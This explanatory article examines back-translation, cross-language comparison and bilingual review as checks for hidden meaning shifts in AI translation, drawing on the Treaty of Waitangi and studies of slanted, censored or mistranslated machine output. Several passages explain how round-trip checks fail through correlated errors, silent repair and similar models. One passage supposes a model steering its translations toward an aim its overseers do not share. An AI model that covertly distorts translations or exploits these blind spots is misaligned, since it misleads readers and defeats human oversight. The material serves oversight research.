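# Back-translation, cross-language comparison and bilingual review as checks for hidden changes of meaning in AI output

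## What a hidden change of meaning is, and who can see it

Back-translation, cross-language comparison and bilingual review check whether meaning stays the same across languages. In back-translation, someone translates a translated text back into its original language and compares the result with the original. Cross-language comparison means asking a system the same question in several languages and comparing the answers. In bilingual review, a person who reads both languages compares the two texts directly. These checks matter for AI oversight because AI models translate, summarise and answer in languages that the people responsible for the models often cannot read. For example, *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports that, according to a leaked company document, Facebook machine-translated posts in other languages so that English-speaking reviewers could decide whether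 to remove them. If the software softens a threat, the reviewer judges a milder post than the one its author wrote and cannot tell this from the English.

The difficulty is older than computers, and a treaty from 1840 shows most of its features.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

On 6 February 1840, William Hobson, acting for the British Crown, and between 43 and 46 Māori chiefs (rangatira) signed a treaty at Waitangi in northern New Zealand. The treaty has an English text and a Māori text. In the first article of the English text, the chiefs cede to Queen Victoria all the rights and powers of "sovereignty". In the Māori text, they give her "te kāwanatanga katoa", complete governance. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, which prints the English text beside a modern translation of the Māori text, calls sovereignty "a much stronger term". In the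 second article, the English text guarantees the chiefs undisturbed possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property, while the Māori text guarantees "te tino rangatiratanga", the full rights of chieftainship.

Kāwanatanga comes from kāwana, a Māori rendering of "governor". The Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims under the treaty, explains in *Signing of te Tiriti* that Māori knew kāwana from the New Testament, where it applied to figures such as Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. Both men governed on behalf of a distant ruler. In *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, the Māori scholar Kawharu (1989) set out to show in English what the signatories would have understood. He concluded that they could not have taken kāwanatanga to mean sovereignty, because nothing in their experience or culture corresponded to sovereignty.

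Someone who read only one of the texts could not have known any of this. More than 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year, but only 39 of them signed a sheet with the English wording. Hobson could not judge the translation well either, because neither he nor his secretary understood much Māori. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward, both fluent, had translated the English draft overnight. In the morning Hobson went over the translation with them and with James Busby, the former British Resident, who had written a good part of the English draft. They changed only the noun for the chiefs' assembly. Just before the signing, William Colenso, the mission's printer, asked Hobson whether the chiefs understood what they were about to sign. Dawson's *Waitangi, Translation, and Metaphor* reproduces the exchange, in which Hobson said, as part of his answer, "They have heard the treaty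 read by Mr. Williams." Hobson was relying on one of the translators for his assurance that the meaning had been conveyed.

People also made back-translations at the time. James Clendon, the United States consul, wanted an English text for Washington and at first could get only translations from the Māori. *Preserved in the Archives of the Colony* (Parkinson, 2004) prints several English versions from the period. In three, the chiefs give up the "government" of their land, and a fourth leaves kāwanatanga in Māori with a footnote. In the version Clendon sent on 20 February, they cede "the entire sovereignty of their country", and the second article has "possession" where others have "chieftainship" or "supremacy". Parkinson identified the handwriting as Busby's. Busby knew what the Māori was supposed to mean and put that meaning back into his English. Clendon warned his superiors that this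 was not the official English, but added, "I think the sense is much the same". When Busby's paper resurfaced in 1992, misdated 4 February, some people speculated that it was the lost English draft, and one writer still insisted on this in 2005.

Some signatories learned of the difference from later events. Nopera Panakareao, a leader of the Te Rarawa people, told a meeting in April 1840 that the Queen would have the shadow of the land and that its substance would stay with the chiefs. Dawson relates that by January 1841 Panakareao had reversed the saying, and said the substance was going to the Europeans.

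### Meaning shifts, covert shifts and distortions

The text before translation is the source text, and the text after it is the target text. A *meaning shift* is a difference between what the source text conveys to its readers and what the target text conveys to its own. The definition mentions readers because of an objection from Dawson. He complains that critics of Williams expect a translator to move meanings undamaged, like a furniture remover, whereas meaning is always meaning to someone. If he is right, every translation contains shifts, and a checker who looks for identical meaning will never finish. But some shifts change what readers go on to expect or do. The two groups of readers in 1840 had different ideas of who would make the law, and it is reasonable to check for that difference even if no Māori word could have removed it entirely.

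A *covert meaning shift* is a change of meaning that a person who reads only one of the two languages cannot see, whether or not anyone intended it. The same shift can be hidden from some people and visible to others. In the Treaty of Waitangi, Hobson and most of the chiefs could not see the gap between "sovereignty" and *kāwanatanga*, but Williams and Busby had both wordings in front of them.

*Systematic distortion* means shifts in meaning that lean in one direction across many texts. A single document can at most raise the suspicion. The two big shifts in the Treaty of Waitangi lean the same way, since the Māori text has the chiefs giving up less in the first article and keeping more in the second, but two shifts are too few to establish a pattern.

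### Why the text does not reveal the cause

Some shifts are scattered errors. A model misreads an idiom or loses a clause, and the damage falls in no particular direction.

Others come from bias in the training data. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that a language model trained on state-censored text is more likely to produce output that aligns with the state. This can happen without the developer intending it, because the text was censored before the model was trained on it.

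The developer who trains a model, or the operator who builds a service on it, may also steer its output on purpose. OTTIAQ, the professional order of translators in Quebec, cites a 2024 study in which the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined five translation services available in China. All five censored certain political or religious words by mistranslating them, and only one told its users. In principle, a model could also steer its output on its own, if training had left it with an aim that its overseers did not share.

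When a sentence about a street protest is missing from a translated news report, the model may have dropped it by accident or because it learned from archives in which such sentences seldom appear, or an operator's filter may have cut it. A person comparing the two texts finds the same gap in each case. If the missing sentences in a larger sample are nearly always about protests, accident is an unlikely explanation. To tell learned bias from steering, an investigator needs evidence from outside the text, such as the training data, the operator's instructions, or the behaviour of the service on test inputs. The gap also doesn't show whether a filter scanned the original or the translation. Lantern, an online digest of research papers, reports from the Chinese study that Alibaba's service and Microsoft's Bing scanned only what the user typed in, whereas Baidu's and Tencent's scanned the translation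 as well.

Professional error-marking makes the same distinction. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme in which reviewers mark each error in a translation and deduct points for its severity. The W3C's *MQM Terminology* lists type, severity and root cause as the attributes of an error. A reviewer can judge type and severity from the source and the translation, but the root cause depends on how the translation was produced.

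Historians of Waitangi have had both texts for more than a century and still disagree about why their meanings differ. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government history site, some blame haste and amateur drafting. Others think that Hobson and his advisers knew exactly what they were doing in the English, or that Williams perhaps chose words that would win Māori agreement because he believed British rule was in Māori interests. Historians also disagree about how far the meaning shifted. In RNZ's *Ned Fletcher* (2022), a radio interview, Fletcher, a historian and lawyer, argues that the English drafters themselves saw sovereignty as compatible with continued Māori self-government. If he is right, they meant less by the English text than later readers found in it. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) reaches a conclusion about the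 treaty's effect without having to decide the motive. Hobson and his agents had explained the treaty aloud as a power to control British subjects, and in the Tribunal's view the agreement lay in what the chiefs assented to on that basis.

### Kinds of shift

MQM defines more than 80 types of issue (Lommel, 2014). Its "accuracy" group, which includes omission and addition, covers whether the target text has the same information as the source. A coarser list is enough for thinking about hidden changes. In the invented examples below, English stands in for both languages.

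| Kind of shift | Source text | What the target text conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The clinic closes at noon on Fridays, except in July. | The clinic closes at noon on Fridays. |
| Addition | The minister resigned. | The minister resigned in disgrace. |
| Changed fact | Take one tablet every eight hours. | Take one tablet every six hours. |
| Changed certainty | The bridge may be unsafe. | The bridge is unsafe. |
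| Deleted agent | She dismissed his concerns. | The concerns were dismissed. |
| Changed connotation | A crowd gathered outside the embassy. | A mob gathered outside the embassy. |
| Changed register | We regret that we cannot offer you a place. | Sorry, you didn't get in. |

These kinds of change overlap. Deleting an agent is also an omission, and a lawyer would call the move from sovereignty to kāwanatanga a changed fact where a casual reader might see only a softer word. Some changes are much easier to prove than others. A wrong dosage is wrong on any reading, but a translator could defend the sentence about his concerns as a matter of style, since nothing in it has become false even though the reader no longer learns who dismissed them. Grammar sometimes forces a choice, as when English "you" must become either *tu* or *vous* in French and the translator has to settle a degree of formality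 that the source left open. For shifts like these, a single sentence is weak evidence. A pattern across many sentences would be much stronger evidence, for example if agents disappeared mostly when they were police officers, and measurements of AI translation have found patterns of this general sort.

### What each check compares

Back-translation compares the source text with a returned source text. Forward translation followed by back-translation is called a round trip. The method's great attraction is that anyone who reads the source language can make the comparison. An English-speaking overseer can apply it to output in Khmer or Amharic with the help of a second translator, human or machine. But the overseer, like Clendon, never examines the target text, so a good match can be weaker evidence that the meaning was preserved than it seems.

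Researchers who build translation systems also use "back-translation" for a way of producing training data, which is unrelated to checking translations. They have a machine translate ordinary text from the target language into the source language, then train a new system on the resulting pairs.

In a cross-language comparison, the model may write each answer afresh, so there may be no source text and translation to compare. For example, a tester asks in English and in Swahili whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, then compares the answers. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which answer to believe. If the answers are numbers, dates or choices from a fixed list, a tester who reads only one of the languages can compare them, provided the question was translated reliably. Comparing free prose requires a bilingual reader or another translation, which may introduce its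 own changes of meaning.

In bilingual review, people who read both languages compare the source text directly with the target text. In principle they can see all seven kinds of shift in the table, but they may still miss a shift, or notice it and not object. The men who went over the treaty on the morning of 5 February did a kind of bilingual review, and they left kāwanatanga in place.

### Adequacy, fluency and the direction of errors

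Specialists who grade translations usually separate *adequacy*, how fully a translation keeps the meaning of the source, from *fluency*, how naturally it reads. Someone who knows only the target language can judge fluency. Judging adequacy requires access to the source or to a human translation that the judge trusts, called a reference translation. A translation can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. Fluent but inadequate translations hide changes of meaning best, because they lack the clumsy wording that would warn the reader.

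*Quality estimation* is automatic scoring of a translation from the source and target texts, without a reference translation. The scorer is typically a model trained on translations that people have rated. A person who reads neither language can run it over a million sentences. It gives each translation a score for quality, but the score doesn't show the direction of any change in meaning.

A quality score that penalises softening and sharpening equally is of limited use against distortion, because it doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. Imagine three systems that each translate the same 1,000 sentences criticising a government. System A softens the criticism in 20 sentences and sharpens it in another 20. System B softens it in 40 and sharpens it in none. Both have an error rate of 4 per cent. But if each change were independently as likely to sharpen as to soften, the chance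 that all 40 of B's changes would soften the criticism would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion. System C changes only ten sentences and softens all ten, for which the chance is 1 in 1,024. C would rank first on quality, although it leans towards the government and A does not.

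## Systematic distortions found in machine translation

In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) look for systematic distortion of stance, the position a text takes for or against something. They compare the stance of source texts with that of their translations and apply two standard statistical tests.

One is McNemar's test, which uses only the texts whose stance changes. If *b* texts change from critical to favourable and *c* change from favourable to critical, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). When both kinds of change are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about one time in twenty. The same formula can be applied to the three imaginary systems that translated criticism of a government, with softening as one direction and sharpening as the other. System A, with 20 changes each way, gets 0, while B gets 40 and C gets 10. The other test, the two-proportion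 z-test, compares the share of favourable texts before and after translation.

Shafiabadi and Yvon first tried the tests on translations they had deliberately distorted, and the results varied with the degree of distortion. They then examined twelve multilingual models, none of which reliably preserved stance in every language direction they tried. A model fails that standard if it is unreliable in just one direction, so it may still do well in most. The tests also need a correct stance label for each text in both languages. If an automatic classifier supplies the labels and scores one language more harshly than the other, a faithful translation will look slanted.

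### Politically loaded words

Some word choices show which side a writer takes, such as "terrorist" instead of "militant", or "Judea and Samaria", an Israeli name for the West Bank. Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, examined how three models handled such terms when translating between Hebrew and English. ChatGPT-4 toned texts down in a left-leaning way when translating into English and leaned right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source.

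The slant appeared mainly in one model, ChatGPT-4, and its direction depended on the target language. Perhaps the model favoured the most common wording in each language, though the comparison doesn't establish this. An evaluator who pooled the two directions might find no slant, because the opposite leanings would offset each other. Back-translation could also miss the slant if the return translation restored the word that the forward translation had changed.

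The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, gives examples in *When Machine Translation Begins to Encode Values* of language models that changed the meaning of political texts. Some turned an attack on a president into neutral or even admiring text, and others rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin. Models also added clarifying comments to translations without marking them as additions. These examples show that such rewriting happens, but estimating how often would also require counting the accurate translations.

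Wholesale rewriting is probably uncommon in machine translation. *ETHICA-MT*, by Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, studied how models translate when ethical approaches to translation conflict, and found that current models mostly default to rendering the source faithfully. This finding is much less reassuring about small distortions. System C was faithful in 990 of 1,000 sentences, which leaves 10 that were not.

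### Weaker emotion and fainter opposition

In *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) ran texts in five languages through three older, openly available translation models and used sentiment classifiers to compare the translations with the originals. They found shifts in sentiment, but no consistent pattern.

Aranberri (2026), in *Crowd-Based Evaluation of Emotion Intensity Preservation in Spanish–Basque Tweet Machine Translation*, found that translation weakened the emotional intensity of tweets. For highly emotional tweets, prompting a large language model to translate reduced the loss, but it remained substantial. The shift is consistently towards weaker emotion and doesn't favour any party or cause, but it could still affect a political debate. If one side writes angrier posts, people who read only translations will underestimate how angry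 that side is.

Human translators also change the sentiment of a text, so machine translation should be compared with their work rather than with perfect preservation. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that in both human and machine translations the frequency of sentiment words moves towards what is normal in the target language. Only machine translation narrowed the overall range of meaning, particularly among epistemic words, which express knowledge, belief or doubt. A narrower choice of these words makes it easier for "may be unsafe" to become "is unsafe".

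*Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) examines whether a text's label, such as a sentiment category, still fits after translation. It reports that this depends heavily on how similar the two cultures are. Large language models encode more cultural knowledge than earlier translation tools, but drawing on it can make label drift worse.

Another way to measure lost stance is to test whether a reader of the translation can still work out how the speaker voted. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament from their speeches, first in the original languages and then in three sets of machine translations. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted "for" or "against" votes that were right with the share of actual ones that GPT-4o found.

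| Text that GPT-4o read | Accuracy (%) | F1, votes for (%) | F1, votes against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 84.20 | 85.00 | 83.35 |
| GPT-4o translation | 78.10 | 80.12 | 75.44 |
| Google Translate | 76.35 | 79.02 | 72.88 |
| T5, an older open model | 75.84 | 78.65 | 72.03 |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The F1 score fell more for votes against (8 to 11 points) than for votes in favour (5 to 6 points). All three translators may have softened opposition. Alternatively, they may have blurred support and opposition equally, which would produce the same numbers if GPT-4o tends to guess "for" when a speech is unclear. A bilingual reader could settle this by examining the speeches for which the prediction changed.

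### Worse translations for some parties

A system can translate one group's words less well without slanting their meaning. Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested for this in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, using speeches from the European Parliament. They applied the standard of group fairness, which requires a system to perform equally well for every group, and classified speakers by party group.

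Lerner and Yvon's dataset aligns sentences from debates held between 2009 and 2011 in 21 languages. Five models translated 23,386 sentences from each language into each of the others, for a total of 420 language pairs. The models were Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama-3.1, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Lerner and Yvon scored the output against the Parliament's own text in the target language with two automatic metrics. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and COMET is a neural model that predicts human ratings.

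A BLEU score of 30 in Finnish and one of 30 in French don't mean the same thing, so averaging the raw scores over all pairs would mislead. Instead, Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight party groups within each language pair. The group with the worst translations got 0 points and the group with the best got 7, and they averaged these points over the 420 pairs. A model that served all groups equally well would give each about 3.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with the groups in rough order from left to right:

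| Party group | Points by BLEU | Points by COMET | BLEU score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Left–Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 | 39.76 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 | 41.59 |
| Greens–European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 | 39.90 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 | 41.12 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 | 41.31 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 | 40.07 |
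| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 | 41.54 |
| Non-attached members | 2.00 | 2.40 | 39.78 |

All five models favoured the large centre-left, centre and centre-right groups over outsiders at both ends of the political spectrum, in much the same pattern. The metrics agree except on the Greens, who score near the fair value on BLEU in every model but near the bottom on COMET.

The points exaggerate the differences between translations, because a group that comes last in every pair gets zero whether it trails by a little or a lot. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups ranged from 0.9 BLEU for translations into Romanian to 3.7 for translations into German, and was 1.8 for translations into English. The source language matters far more. The same model scored 33.2 BLEU when translating into English from Lithuanian and 48.7 from Spanish.

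Lerner and Yvon tested whether the differences between parties arose because the outsiders talked about harder subjects, using the parliamentary committee responsible for each debate as a stand-in for its topic. After controlling for topic, party still had a statistically significant effect in at least 255 of the 420 pairs by BLEU, and at least 405 by COMET. They ran the same check for the language in which the member had originally spoken. Party again had a significant effect in most pairs for most models, but for the smaller Qwen3 model the BLEU count fell to 179, fewer than half.

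These BLEU scores do not measure political slant. A radical-left speech can lose two points because the model chose clumsy synonyms, dropped a clause or toned down an accusation, and the score is the same in each case. Only toning down the accusation misrepresents the speaker's politics, although clumsy wording may make the speaker sound less competent. Lerner and Yvon want human judgments to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

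### Choices that the source or the user leaves open

Bias in translation is easiest to isolate when the source text leaves out a detail that the translation must include. Basque has no grammatical gender, so someone translating a Basque sentence about a doctor into Spanish or French often has to choose a masculine or feminine form. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces WinoMTeus, a test set that uses gender-neutral Basque occupations. If a model chooses the same gender for most members of an occupation, that preference cannot come from the source text.

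In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) did not name the target language. They gave eight models recipes in English and asked for translations into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", with "neighbour" as a neutral comparison. They wrote the requests in English and 16 other languages. The recipes included national dishes and plain pancakes, and contained no conflict terms.

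The models often picked a target language instead of asking which one the user meant. All eight chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. All eight also chose Arabic for requests in Hebrew, Spanish for Portuguese and Lao for Thai. Russian was the most frequent choice overall, and no model defaulted to the language of the company that built it.

Beyond that core, the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 11 pairings of request language and output language, against 42 for the Chinese model GLM-5. The four Chinese models resembled one another most, but the developer's country doesn't explain all the differences. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced about as many pairings as the Chinese models, and when GPT-5 switched language, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American models. Mistral Large, from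 France, almost stopped switching language when the word was "coloniser". GPT-5 and Claude asked for clarification most often.

The 15,680 responses came from running 1,568 combinations of model and prompt ten times each. The setting used makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so the repeats add little evidence. The experiment measured which language a model chose and did not examine whether the recipe was translated correctly. A user can usually see that the answer is in Russian, so this is a visible political assumption rather than a hidden change of meaning. Checking the translated recipe against the original would not detect it, since every quantity and instruction could be correct.

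### One document, two commentaries

People often ask a model to explain a foreign document as well as translate it, and the explanation may introduce its own slant. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov held two conversations with the model, one prompted in Russian and one in Ukrainian, and in each asked for a translation, then a political analysis, then an account of the signatories.

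The Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and the statement a "manifesto of limited sovereignty of the elected authority". The Ukrainian analysis called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and the statement a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty". Both analyses contained the same facts, including the date, the kinds of organisation that signed and Zelensky's 73 per cent of the vote, so a fact-checker would have passed both.

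Gorovaia and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that translation is not politically neutral, but Smirnov compared the analyses, not the translations. Translating the Russian analysis back into English would reproduce its hostility, because the slant arose when the model wrote it. The finding is closer to the differences that appear when people ask a model the same question in several languages. It also rests on a single pair of conversations. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and Smirnov acknowledges that this could explain some of the contrast. Repeating each conversation many times would separate the effect of language from this variation.

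### Two mistranslations on Meta's platforms

Social media companies automatically translate posts for readers who may never look at the original. Al Sharou and Moorkens (2024), in *Transitude*, describe a research project on how these translations can misinform people by distorting the intention and sentiment of posts. Two translation errors by Meta drew wide press coverage.

In October 2023, news outlets reported that Instagram had inserted the word "terrorists" into English translations of some Palestinian users' profiles. The profiles combined the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". In July 2025, the office of Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic translation turned this into a statement that Siddaramaiah himself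 had died. Meta apologised in both cases and said it had fixed the fault.

The Kannada error was a serious change of fact, comparable to a wrong dose in a clinical translation, but it didn't favour any political side. The Instagram error plainly maligned a group. A tester could have investigated whether it belonged to a wider pattern by putting other nationalities and flags into the same profile and comparing the results. Neither error is evidence that anyone at Meta wanted the outcome.

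### Where the slants come from

Lerner and Yvon, in *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, a follow-up from 2026, looked for the origin of the gap between parties. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of *L* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PPL = 2^(−(1/*L*) Σ log₂ P(*tᵢ* | *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Party groups whose speeches had higher perplexity tended to rank lower for translation quality, in all five models. When the models had the source text in view, the rank correlation for their pre-trained versions lay between −0.57 and −0.95. With only eight groups, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.74 to pass the usual test of significance, and several were not. Lerner and Yvon take the pattern to mean that the bias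 comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later training hardly affects it.

Other distortions seem to respond more to post-training, the later stage in which a model is trained, for example, to follow instructions. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that post-training reduces a model's default to masculine forms. Gorovaia and colleagues cite work by Bladon and Bent that traces much of the geopolitical bias in language models to post-training. These results can all be right because unequal quality, a default to masculine forms and a preference for one country's position are different distortions.

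A slant that enters during post-training may come from the preferences of the raters the model learned from rather than from deliberate steering. Smirnov suggests this as one possible source of the contrast between the Russian and Ukrainian analyses, but thinks it more likely that the Russian text the model learned from about Ukrainian civil society came disproportionately from state media. Without the training data, Smirnov cannot decide between the two explanations. The GDELT Project attributes the rewritten Kremlin statements to safety training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Gorovaia and colleagues warn against reading any intent into their results, because a model that answers a Ukrainian request about the "enemy" in Russian may be repeating an association from its training data.

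## What a matching back-translation proves

An overseer who reads only English cannot look for these slants in a Khmer or Amharic text, but can compare a back-translation with the English original. A match is some evidence that the text in between is faithful. The strength of that evidence depends on who made the back-translation and how, and it is weaker when a single language model translates in both directions.

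### Brislin's procedure

The usual procedure comes from cross-cultural psychology, where researchers need to ask the same questions of people who speak different languages. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) had 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays on three subjects at two levels of difficulty. He judged equivalence by five criteria, some based on comparing meanings and others on predicting that people would respond in the same way to the original and the translation.

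Researchers who cite Brislin usually have one bilingual person translate the questionnaire and another, who has not seen the original, translate it back. They then compare the two versions in the original language. *Validation of the pregnancy-related anxiety scale (PrAS) for pregnant women in Indonesia* states that if the two English versions are identical, the Indonesian version "may be considered equivalent to the original". If the comparison finds errors of meaning, the translators redo those passages, as *Arabic translation, adaptation and modification of the dialysis symptom index* describes.

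The method is still the norm in health research. *Conducting cross-cultural, multi-lingual or multi-country scale development and validation* reviewed 118 studies that used a measurement scale in more than one language. Eighty reported how they translated it, and most of those used some form of back-and-forth translation. In *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, Dept remarks that people often forget that Brislin also described the method's shortcomings.

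Health researchers now involve more people in translating questionnaires. A widely used guideline from 2000, summarised by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2010), calls for at least two independent forward translators, a third person to help them agree on one version, a return translator who has not seen the original, an expert committee, and a trial of the questionnaire. Fatima, Arslan and colleagues (2021) followed this pattern for a knee injury questionnaire in *Translation, cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the Urdu version*. Their two return translators were native English speakers who did not know what the questionnaire was meant to measure.

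It is better to use back-translators who don't know the subject, because an expert knows what a question ought to ask and may supply the right wording even where the translation is wrong. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Face Validity of the Functional Mobility Assessment* used non-experts for this reason, since they might reveal unexpected meanings. James Busby, by contrast, knew what the Treaty of Waitangi was meant to say, and he put "sovereignty" back into it when he translated it back into English.

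A blind return translation can expose errors in the forward translation. In *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the “Protocolo de Avaliação Miofuncional Orofacial MBGR”*, two people independently translated 1,618 words and phrases of a clinical protocol from English back into Portuguese. They differed on 444 of them, mostly by choosing different synonyms. But comparing their versions with the original also exposed misunderstandings. The forward translator had turned *espirros em salva*, sneezing in bursts, into "uncontrolled sneezing", and one return translator rendered this literally as *espirros sem controle*. The researchers could see the error because the return translator reproduced it instead of correcting it.

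Researchers can also undo the benefit of keeping back-translators blind to the original when they merge the back-translations. Two back-translations of the Functional Mobility Assessment gave its title as "Functional Mobility Evaluation" and "Functional Mobility Assessment". The team merged them by always choosing the wording closer to the original, then sent the result to the questionnaire's authors, who found it compatible with their own version. The difference in the title was harmless, but if only one of the back-translations had revealed a serious error, the same rule would have removed the evidence before the questionnaire's authors could see it.

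### One model translating both ways

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests language models by having each one translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then translate each result back into English. Three other language models compare the returned sentences with the originals and score how much of the meaning survived.

The request for the return translation is separate and doesn't include the original, so the model is blind in Brislin's sense. (If an overseer makes both requests in one conversation, the model can still see the original and is no longer blind.) But Brislin's procedure also uses two people, whose vocabularies and misconceptions differ. A model translating in both directions has the same gaps each time. If it has learned to treat a Khmer word for "governance" as the equivalent of "sovereignty", it will translate "sovereignty" into that word and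 then back into "sovereignty", and the English will match despite the error.

Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the forward and back translations can cancel out, and that a bad score doesn't show which translation caused it. A benchmark can still rank models by how much meaning usually survives despite these problems, but they matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular document.

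### The steps from a match to a faithful translation

The inference from "the returned text matches the source" to "the target text is faithful" needs five premises:

1. The return translation is accurate.
2. Its errors are independent of the errors in the forward translation.
3. Whatever matters in the target text can show in the source language.
4. The person or program that compares the two texts notices the differences.
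5. Nobody has trained the system in a way that rewards it for passing the check.

The premises overlap, since training can also make a return translation inaccurate. It is still useful to examine them separately, because the remedies differ.

### Is the return translation accurate?

An inaccurate return translation can make a good translation look bad. In a 2005 paper, the linguist Harold Somers gave the example of "Select this link to look at our home page", which a program translated into serviceable Italian. The return translation began "Selections this connection in order to watch". Someone who saw only the English would have blamed the Italian. *SemMT* (2020), which uses round trips to test translation software, also notes that when a sentence comes back wrong, it is unclear which of the two translations failed.

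Somers's other example shows the opposite. A program translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as *melharuco para o tat*. It translated "tit" as the bird and left "tat" unchanged because it had no translation for the word. The Portuguese phrase is meaningless, yet the program translated it back as "tit for tat".

This short phrase shows two blind spots of back-translation. With "tit", the program made cancelling errors: it translated the word as the name of the bird, then translated it back to the right word because the bird's English name happens to be spelled the same way. With "tat", it copied the English word into the Portuguese and back again.

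An automatic comparison can give a perfect score to a sentence that was never translated. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, scored German translations by translating them back into English with Google Translate and measuring how similar the result was to the original. In some cases the forward translator had left the whole sentence in English, so the return translation matched the original and received a perfect score. This happened mostly with sentences made up of names, such as those of books, people and institutions. This is the easiest error of its kind to catch, because a program can search the target text for strings copied from the source, and an overseer who knows no German can still recognise an English sentence.

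Silent repair is harder to catch. A return translator sees an odd or merely unusual sentence and writes what its author probably meant. Human translators do this too, but language models are especially prone to it because they learn to produce likely text. A model may return "Take one tablet every six hours" as "every eight hours" if eight hours is much more common for that medicine.

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, measured how often errors remain visible in a return translation. Programs planted 5,332 errors in published farm machinery manuals in 24 languages other than English, one per passage, for example by changing a number or weakening "must" to "should". EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, then translated the passages into English, and rule-based checks showed whether each error was still there. The model had made neither the original translations nor the errors, so the test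 isolates the effect of the return translation.

Before any special training, the model exposed every changed unit, 97 per cent of changed numbers and 94 per cent of weakened obligations. It did less well with removed negations (85 per cent) and with words replaced by their opposites, such as "raise" for "lower" (70 per cent). Not all the missed errors were repaired in the back-translation, because the rules also counted an error as missed when the English came back garbled. These results are good for a small model, and they show that a back-translation can expose many errors when the return translator has no part in causing them.

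### Do the two translations fail independently?

If the forward and return translators err independently, their errors will seldom coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

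*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The same formula can describe a round trip. Let *p*₁ be the share of sentences that the forward translator gets wrong, say 5 per cent, and *p*₂ the share in which the return translator makes the reverse mistake, say 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, they coincide in 0.5 per cent of sentences, and the round trip hides a tenth of the forward errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it hides about half. If the return translator shares all of the forward translator's misconceptions, the round trip hides every forward error.

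Several studies have measured how often language models make the same errors, although with questions and claims rather than translations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

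Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for these similarities. In one unexpected overlap, a model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

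Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity, which also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. For back-translation, this means that a better return translator makes fewer errors, but those that remain are more likely to coincide with the errors of a good forward translator.

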